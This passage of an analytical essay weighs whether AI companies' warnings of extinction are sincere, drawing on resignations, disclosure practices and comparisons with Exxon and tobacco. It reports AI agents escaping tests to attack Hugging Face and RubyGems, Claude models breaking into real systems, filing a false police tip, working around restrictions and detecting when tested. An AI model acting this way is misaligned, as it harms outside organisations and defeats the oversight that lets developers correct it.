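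Hubinger's figure need not rest on a secret result, even though he sees models that the public doesn't. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). The survey questions had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger is more pessimistic than those researchers were. Still, they reached roughly similar numbers four years earlier without access to Anthropic's models.

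Developers could make their fears easier to check by forecasting smaller, dated events. Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months comes closer to this, although a year without such a takeover would not prove him wrong to worry.

### What Coxon and his colleagues said

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

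Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". By his account, hidden fear describes Anthropic better than it describes OpenAI, though he had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that people at the company really believed AI could kill everyone. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". This statement got less attention than his 10% figure for the chance of extinction, which can only be a guess. It is better evidence because he leads the work that would produce such a plan and is in a very good position to know whether one exists.

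Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He added that today's techniques can "nudge AIs towards better behavior", but that nobody can rely on them to make a model safe. He also observed that senior employees are the most concerned, which has at least two possible explanations. They may have seen more alarming evidence, or they may have been worried from the start. The second is quite likely at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to start a company that has always presented itself as more safety-minded.

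Neither Hubinger nor Marks directly confirmed that executives sound more frightened in private. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, came closer when he called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Fortune, 2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei publicly said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

More employees soon joined in, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but he found the pace of progress terrifying.

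These posts show that several well-informed people are sincerely frightened, or at least willing to say they are under their own names. They don't show how common that fear is, because employees who thought Coxon was exaggerating had less reason to post and would not have made Zeteo's list. A July letter is better evidence that the concern is widespread. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, calling for tools to slow automated AI development, though someone could sign it without expecting extinction.

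Coxon offered no documents. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had shared no emails or screenshots and had named no project that regulators could stop. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because he had not revealed any non-public information about either company.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what he and some of his colleagues believe, but very weak evidence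 that either company has hidden a particular fact.

### Models nobody outside has seen

On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a new model on 28 August and that this model was significantly more powerful than Astra. People outside the company then knew the model existed but had no way to find out what it could do.

AI developers, like carmakers, have ordinary commercial reasons to keep unfinished products secret. Secrecy before release matters more with AI because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test. Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, and one of them was a research model for Anthropic's internal use, about as capable as Claude Mythos 5.

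Axios argued in September that it would be reckless to ignore AI insiders' fears, because they see models the public doesn't. But it also called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Outsiders can't check the warnings without access to the unreleased models.

### Agreements to stay silent

For years, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. They could not disclose this promise, and anyone who refused to make it risked losing shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper exposed the practice in Vox in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about it, and OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements.

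The following month, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter. They asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). About half signed anonymously. The signers said confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking, but Newton, in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, observed that they gave few details of what they would have said.

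The agreements make former employees' silence hard to interpret. One who said nothing about OpenAI before May 2024 may have had no complaints, or may have been protecting a large amount of money.

Some former employees also said that OpenAI restricted what they could publish while they worked there. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the agreement, told Fortune (2024) that researchers trying to publish work on the risks of highly capable AI faced a "chilling effect". He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. Miles Brundage, who had led a team preparing for such AI, left in October 2024 and wrote that OpenAI had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research (Fortune, 2024).

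Both men had left in frustration, and neither account shows that OpenAI suppressed a particular finding. But if they are right, OpenAI in 2024 was stricter about some research into the dangers of its product than Exxon was in the 1980s, when its scientists published their climate results.

### Slow to notice, slow to tell

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form there, indicating it might have information about one of the cases.

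The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They searched the site's records and found that it had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports. The police were angry about the false tip and about not hearing of it for months. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families," their statement began.

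The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to notice the tip, so they do not prove that it delayed disclosing the tip once it knew. The company was slow either to find out what its model had done or to tell the people affected. But the tip was in a spam folder, and the police would probably never have learned about it if Anthropic had not told them.

Another incident took even longer to become known. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did during a test. It disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January. It then searched around 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incidents as severe.

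Anthropic had evidence of a break-in for about seven months without knowing the break-in had happened. This could hardly have happened with Exxon's climate research, because scientists wrote the memos for managers to read. AI developers produce far more records than their employees can read, so they too are unaware of some of what the public doesn't know about their models.

Quick disclosure can also be misleading. On 30 July Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures. A setup mistake had connected the tests to the real internet, and Claude seemed to have attacked real companies because it thought they were part of a simulation, as it had repeatedly written in its reasoning.

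By September Anthropic no longer fully believed this. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

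Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, which made its model look worse. But the more reassuring version had been public for six weeks, and only Anthropic had both the transcripts and the model needed to rerun them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and METR released a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

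A week later, the three denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they had before, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

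Korbak said that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as its reason for firing him, without giving details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

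OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no further details.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has good reasons for strict rules about sensitive material, since a leak could help a competitor or someone attacking its systems, and well-meaning employees can break those rules. But OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and it has an interest in controlling what an evaluator hears.

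Even if the dismissals were fair, they could make other employees more cautious. A researcher who is unsure whether a document is too sensitive to show to METR now has a strong reason to withhold it, and METR might not know that anything was missing.

### What the companies publish

AI developers also publish a good deal that makes them look bad. When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a long document about the model's tests and the problems they revealed. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. The card covers tests of whether the models helped with prohibited requests, and tests for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly.

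Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, in which it argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models from summer 2025 did not pose a significant risk of sabotage that could later contribute to a catastrophe. Readers can check an argument like this for mistakes, which they can't do with a bare statement that a model is safe.

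A system card can contain only what the company has found. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found in the break-ins. It had never tried a hacking exercise in which some clues pointed to a simulation, others pointed to the real internet, and the task had no permitted solution. Even someone who had read every system card carefully would therefore have been surprised by the break-ins.

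Partly for this reason, Anthropic has begun to publish reports about its models' behaviour between releases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or worked around restrictions to reach data and web pages. In most of these cases, Claude could not finish a task as given and found a way around the obstacle when it should have stopped.

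Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It told every government agency involved and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. But Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. These reasons are sensible, but without the missing information readers have to rely on Anthropic's own judgement of how serious the cases were.

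Outside bodies have also published criticism. The UK AI Security Institute reported Claude Mythos 5's behaviour more than two months before Anthropic published its own analysis. On 22 October, METR published a review that found gaps in how OpenAI had monitored its internal AI agents.

### What can outsiders check?

Nobody owns the atmosphere, so scientists could study it without Exxon's permission. Academic and government researchers made forecasts about as good as Exxon's. When Exxon's executives questioned the science, the public still had the evidence but lost a warning it might have trusted.

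Only the developer has the evidence about an unreleased AI model. Independent researchers can't build their own copy, so they may have no way to discover a bad result unless the company discloses it. An AI developer could therefore do more harm by withholding its measurements than Exxon could have done by withholding its climate forecasts.

People can test a model themselves once it is on sale, although testing it with the safeguards off still requires the company's cooperation. The results are harder to interpret than a temperature record because a model, unlike carbon dioxide, may behave differently when it is being tested. Coxon told Mills that AI models can detect when somebody is testing them, and that this is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. Anthropic says nobody yet knows how to build tests that reliably show how a model will behave in ordinary use.

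The most promising arrangement so far is Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the four break-ins. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The investigation was initially due to last eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. No historian had this kind of access to Exxon in 1982. But Anthropic granted the access voluntarily, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

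Nobody can be sure they have seen all the relevant internal documents from either industry. A Massachusetts lawsuit was still turning up new Exxon papers in 2026, and Roger Cohen's 1982 letter about the scientific consensus became public more than 30 years after he wrote it. Exxon's scientists and managers wrote their memos for colleagues, so the memos are better evidence of private belief than a social media post. Internal emails could settle whether AI executives are more frightened than they admit, but Coxon didn't publish any.

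## Why would a company warn about its own product?

People tend to trust a statement against interest, which is a claim that would hurt the speaker if others believed it. If Lee Raymond had told the World Petroleum Congress in 1997 that oil was heating the planet, nobody would have suspected him of trying to sell more oil. When the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, many people do suspect a sales pitch.

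Whether they are right depends partly on whether a company gains more than it loses by warning the public. Suppose a warning brings the company benefits worth $b$, such as press coverage and eager investors, and costs it $c$ in lost customers and stricter laws. An executive who really fears the technology also places some value, $v$, on having warned people.

$$\text{An executive who is not afraid warns if } b > c$$

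$$\text{An executive who is afraid warns if } b + v > c$$

If $b$ is 2, $c$ is 5 and $v$ is 4, only the frightened executive gives a warning, so a warning is good evidence of fear. If $b$ rises to 6, both executives give one. The warning is then cheap talk, a statement an executive can make without loss whether or not it is true. The speaker may still mean it, since a frightened executive would give the same warning.

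### Sincere belief

Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) discusses a book about the AI race by Garrison Lovely, the journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter. Lovely once asked an employee of a leading AI company whether the founders took the risk of extinction seriously. The employee had talked about it privately with "basically everyone relevant" and thought the concern was usually genuine. Lovely had the same impression from his own reporting.

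An anonymous employee's word is weak evidence by itself. But if the fear is real, we would expect at least some executives to have expressed it before they had anything to sell. Altman did so ten months before he and Musk announced OpenAI.

People with no company to promote had been worried about AI for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. In an online supplement, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, they recall telling Altman and Musk, before OpenAI existed, that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei against building ever larger models.

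However, a person can benefit from warning about AI before there is a product. Richard Seymour, a British socialist author, points out in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. A new laboratory needs money and researchers, and a frightening story about its rival could help it get both.

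Warnings from people who have left are more convincing. A resignation can be a costly signal, meaning a sacrifice that someone would not make without holding the belief it expresses. The writer Andrew Doyle recounts that Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, quit in February 2026, declared that "the world is in peril" and announced plans to study poetry, which offers no obvious way to profit from the warning. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, reports that two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, announced within days of Coxon's resignation that they were leaving to work for METR.

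Leaving a company doesn't always mean giving up its shares, and skilled AI researchers can easily find other work. Daniel Kokotajlo took a clearer financial risk when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI.

Even some people who reject the warnings think the staff are sincere. The AI researcher Gary Marcus considers it absurd to expect extinction by 2030, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he defended Coxon against personal attacks and credited him with showing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking.

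Employees can be sincere about AI risk even if their employer is cynical about it. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but in a social media post that same month he called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. These opinions are consistent if executives are using their employees' fears to their own advantage.

### Advertising by alarm

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Critics who attack a technology as terrifyingly powerful help spread the belief that it is. Vinsel was not thinking only of companies. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes a later article in which he complained about academics who study the newest hyped technology instead of older technologies that are already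 hurting people.

Joseph Bernstein had made a similar argument about social media. In his view, alarm about disinformation on Facebook supported the company's sales pitch, because a website that could swing an election could presumably also sell shampoo. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes both Bernstein and Brian Merchant, who wrote in the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI did not need to worry about scaring off customers when it was selling "fearsome power".

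Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks that warnings about AI, even alarmist ones, help to sell it, whether or not anyone intends them to. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share sales. Investors who pay that much want to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history, and a machine that could wipe out civilisation would seem able to handle routine tasks such as answering emails. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise argues that predictions of disaster impress investors and attract the press.

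AI companies probably don't win over ordinary customers with fear. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The commercials encouraged people to let AI organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. Fear could still appeal to investors, however.

Warnings may also appeal to business customers if the company offers protection from the danger it describes. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic courts businesses by emphasising how seriously it takes safety. A reputation for safety is worth more if customers think AI is dangerous.

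In the summer of 2026, AI developers had plenty of dangers they could have advertised, but they were less keen to discuss some of them. Futrelle writes that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a widely used code repository. Security researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI insisted that the agents' actions were "benign". Anthropic at first described its own models' break-ins as closer to operational failures.

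A company that only wanted to look powerful would have publicized these attacks more. OpenAI and Anthropic behaved more like ordinary companies with customers to reassure and lawsuits to avoid. An executive can discuss extinction in the next decade at little risk to the company, but the victim of last month's break-in might sue. This is some evidence that companies can issue general warnings without much consequence, and against the idea that all danger is good publicity.

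### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle, who ran the staff of the Federal Trade Commission during the Reagan years, noticed that some regulations had two different groups of supporters. Reason's *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains the example that gave his theory its name. Baptists campaign for a law against selling alcohol on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same law because it closes the legal shops for a day.

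The Baptists give politicians a moral argument they can repeat in public, and the bootleggers profit without having to persuade anyone that bootlegging is good. Yandle published the theory in the magazine *Regulation* in 1983, according to Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists*. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by an economist who had served under several administrations, found that such coalitions are universal but that different moral arguments succeed under different governments.

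In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in an essay with a section called "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen, 2023). He cast sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists and executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. The fear is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit, usually to shut out competitors.

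A strict rule can help the companies that have to obey it. Suppose that tests and paperwork for a licence cost $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The expense might drive the start-up out of the market, which would leave the large company with one less competitor.

Gizmodo suggested two other advantages when the extinction statement came out in May 2023. A regulated company can answer critics by saying it obeys the law, as oil and gas companies do. A weak national law can also keep states from passing stronger ones. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* raised the concern that open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, might not survive rules written for big companies.

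In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state laws that were hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

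If AI companies wanted regulation to shut out smaller competitors, they should welcome expensive rules that apply to everyone. Altman asked for licences only for systems above a certain level of capability, as Fortune (2023) notes. That would spare most start-ups, though not one that was about to catch up with OpenAI. He threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its proposed AI rules, then changed his mind. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules.

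Companies that oppose regulatory bills are unlikely to be warning about extinction to get just any regulation, but they might still want rules they have written themselves. This version of the accusation fits the evidence better but is harder to test, because a company can have good reasons to support one bill and oppose another.

Yandle's theory also applies to people who oppose a law. Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists, and investors in AI start-ups would gain from lighter regulation. Their motives deserve as much suspicion as Altman's, though they may still be right.

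### Distraction from present harms

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research linking smoking to disease. According to Kayser-Bril, they decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became a corporate slogan. He thinks AI executives protect their business differently, by drawing attention away from present harms and toward a future catastrophe.

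Kayser-Bril points out that documents on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. He also thinks Musk had used the same trick before. In 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, and Kayser-Bril says he did so to derail a plan for high-speed trains in California. None of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 stopped work on their own models. Kayser-Bril doubts they plotted together, and thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

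The comparison with tobacco is useful, but a cigarette company that wanted more research was asking lawmakers to wait, while an AI executive who warns of extinction is asking them to act, even if on a harm that has not happened yet. Such a warning protects the company only if lawmakers then do less about other harms, and experiments and voting records can help show whether they do.

If the distraction argument explained why companies warn about extinction, the companies facing the most complaints about present harm should warn about it the most. Meta is one of those companies, but its leaders dismiss the risk of extinction, and its experts answered addiction claims in court with an argument much like the tobacco industry's.

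Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 fits poorly with the claim that he warns of extinction to distract lawmakers. The hearing was an excellent chance to do so, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares, he did not mention the threat to humanity's existence that he had described in 2015. He instead listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy, which are the subjects he supposedly wanted senators to forget. He signed the extinction statement later that month.

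Other evidence supports Kayser-Bril. Gizmodo found that a long post about governing superintelligence, which OpenAI published in the same period, contained a single vague reference to the risks of existing AI. OpenAI did discuss present harms with senators, but it may have done so because the senators were going to ask about them anyway.

The distinction between present and future harm has since become less clear. When AI agents attack a real company, they cause harm now and also show the behaviour that people worry about in more capable systems.

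### Recruitment and legal cover

Warnings can also help a company hire. A researcher who fears AI would probably rather work for people who share the fear, and Amodei says new employees have joined Anthropic because of particular safety practices. This could explain why a company would keep warning even if investors and customers disliked it. But recruits who take the warnings seriously will notice if the company does not. Coxon left Anthropic four months after moving there from OpenAI.

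Another reason is legal, because an American company that wants to sell shares to the public must tell investors what could go wrong. In the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic thought its ability to measure whether its models were aligned might decline, and doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

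Ortutay counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, or about 28%. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks, or about 15%, although Musk has long warned about AI. The difference suggests that Anthropic disclosed more than the law required, but its risk pages also cover its dispute with the Pentagon and its need for computing power, so the page count is only a rough measure of its concern about AI.

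The State of AI argues that Anthropic risked little by talking about extinction, which helped it stand out from competitors, until its directors had to sign a legal document on the subject. Signing does make false statements riskier, but leaving out a danger is much riskier for a company than exaggerating one, so even a cynical board would probably have included the warning.

The filing also bears on whether warning about AI is profitable. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). If it had found that safety reliably brought in customers, it would have had every reason to tell them. A wish for legal protection cannot explain what Altman wrote on his personal blog in 2015, when he had no AI company to protect.

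### Was it a Big Tech conspiracy?

Some critics combine these explanations and claim that the technology industry as a whole invented or spread the fear of extinction to serve its own interests. The idea began on the left, but the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance have made similar arguments. In late 2024 Lovely replied by looking at what the richest companies had said.

Nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were then technology firms, and they accounted for half of the growth in the S&P 500 index of large American companies in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Musk was the only one of their current leaders who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. If talk of extinction served these companies' interests, their leaders should have been among its keenest promoters. Apple's Tim Cook avoided the question when asked about extinction on television, and called for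 regulation. Sundar Pichai did say in 2023 that people might one day lose control of the technology, in an interview that CBS put mainly behind a paywall.

This is strong evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence against hype by particular companies. Apple and Amazon already had very profitable businesses outside AI, which a panic about AI could harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had much less to lose, and a small company that needs billions of dollars for a product that does not exist yet has more reason to call it the most important in history.

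Someone who doesn't warn about AI's dangers may still believe in them. Several people told Lovely that Google co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill everyone but doesn't much mind. Page reportedly called efforts to prevent this "speciesist".

Altman and Amodei had softened their tone by then, and Lovely thought fear of regulation might be the main reason. If they had wanted strict laws to shut out competitors, their warnings should have become more alarming as lawmakers in California and elsewhere began to write such laws.

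A reader of Lovely's article objected that Altman's record fits opportunism well, because he talked about extinction when he needed support for a new organisation devoted to safety, then played down the risk once there was more money in sounding optimistic. The reader doubted that the same was true of most people in the industry. Lovely largely agreed about Altman, and thought OpenAI had gained more from hype than anyone else, but guessed that Altman had believed his warning in 2015. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, and many people in Altman's circle were reading it.

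The timing of the 2026 warnings does little to help decide between the two explanations. Altman and Amodei warned about AI again in September, just after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Executives who only wanted to avoid regulation would have picked a better moment. But the two were also preparing to sell shares, which is consistent with a sales pitch. AI agents had just attacked several companies, which would have given Altman and Amodei a reason to speak whether they were frightened or only looking for something to talk about.

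### Mixed motives and true warnings

In Yandle's story the Baptist and the bootlegger are different people, but an AI executive can be both. Someone can sincerely fear AI, believe that careful people ought to build it first, and become very rich by acting on that belief. As Seymour puts it, "the risk is the justification" for building. Such a person doesn't need to lie, but may find it hard to tell which of their beliefs they would still hold if those beliefs lost them money.

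The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that technology companies spent years promoting the myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. If he is right, signs that the companies are sincere will not show whether their belief is reasonable. People who already fear AI choose to work at companies like Anthropic and then spend their days with colleagues who agree with them.

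A bad motive would not make the warning false. Let $W$ be the event that a company warns of a danger. A listener can update the odds that the danger is real as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(W \mid \text{danger is real})}{P(W \mid \text{danger is not real})}$$

If an AI company would issue the same warning whether or not its technology was dangerous, the warning is not evidence either way. Someone who already thought there was a 5% chance of catastrophe should still think so. A self-interested warning would be a reason to think AI is safe only if companies were more likely to warn about a harmless technology than a dangerous one, but many people take it as reassurance.

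A company's motive matters when its word is the only evidence, but it matters less when evidence also comes from elsewhere. Three people who were not speaking for an AI developer have also described the risk as serious, though all of them could be mistaken. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, told the BBC in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable". Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 15% in 2023, and called that optimistic. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover.

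Sceptics have to examine the danger itself, and Seymour tries to. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so nobody should imagine it plotting to survive. But a thermostat can overheat a house without having a real goal, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have done the same damage whether or not they wanted anything. Neither example settles whether the same kind of failure could ever kill everyone, which is a much harder question.

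Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026) lists earlier predictions of doom that did not come true, including the fear that a particle accelerator would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. It then recalls that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf did eventually come, but by then nobody was listening.

### Why didn't oil companies use alarm?

An oil company could not have made its product more attractive by warning about the climate. Drivers buy petrol to power their cars, and carbon dioxide is a waste product. Telling drivers that burning petrol could melt the ice caps would not have given them a reason to think the fuel worked better.

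The same ability often makes AI both dangerous and useful. A model that can break into a bank's computers can probably also find the flaws that the bank needs to fix. A claim that AI might outwit all of humanity also implies that AI could do a lot of profitable work first.

This does not apply to every danger. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He means to show how absurd AI developers sound, and the example also shows why Ford would never make such an announcement, since a truck that catches fire is just a bad truck. But a carmaker might happily tell customers that a sports car is too powerful for an inexperienced driver.

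Nuclear power companies were in much the same position as Ford. The risk of a meltdown does not make a reactor's electricity any better, so they had no reason to advertise it. AI developers likewise have little to gain from publicizing that a model makes up facts or sends the police a false tip. If they are advertising through fear, we would expect them to prefer discussing dangers that make their models look clever.

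The companies also needed different things from investors. In 1980, Exxon already had oil fields and millions of customers, and a serious climate policy could have left some of its oil in the ground. AI developers are asking investors to pay now for abilities their models may have later. A frightening forecast can make those abilities seem closer and more valuable, if investors don't expect governments to stop the work in response.

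The oil industry did eventually issue warnings that served its interests, when the Global Climate Coalition and its allies told Americans that the Kyoto treaty would raise petrol prices.

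## Does a warning from the maker persuade people?

People who hear a company's warning have to guess the company's motive, and their guess affects whether they believe the warning. Psychologists have studied such guesses since the 1950s.

### Arguing against your own interest

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read a speaker's views on whether the courts should have more power or less. Some thought the speaker was a prosecutor and others thought he was a criminal. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for less power, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more. A chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly uses the experiment to illustrate how people trust speakers who can set aside their own interests.

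The criminal argued for tougher courts, which would have been bad for him, so readers could find no selfish reason for what he said. The psychologist Harold Kelley described a general pattern in which listeners are less inclined to believe that the facts led a speaker to an opinion if the speaker has an obvious ulterior motive, and more inclined to believe it if the speaker has a motive to say the opposite.

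Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at what listeners suspect. Participants read about a company, the main industry in its town, that was polluting a river. It could make major changes to its waste disposal, which might ruin it financially, or gradual ones, which might destroy the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the major changes. Some participants learned whether he had worked for industrial or environmental interests, and some learned whether he was speaking to company workers or to environmentalists and people who made money from tourism.

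*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes how participants judged a lawyer with an environmental background. When he spoke in line with that background, they thought he was sincere but that it had distorted his view of the facts (a "knowledge bias"). When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, they suspected him of hiding his real opinion (a "reporting bias"). In both cases he was less persuasive than when his speech went against his background or his audience's views.

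People may suspect AI developers of a reporting bias if they think executives talk about extinction to attract investors, or of a knowledge bias if they think frightened people choose to work at Anthropic and then frighten each other. Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation note, quoted by Serazio, that the fear inside AI companies "is not a marketing stunt". Believing him would remove the suspicion of a reporting bias, but not of a knowledge bias.

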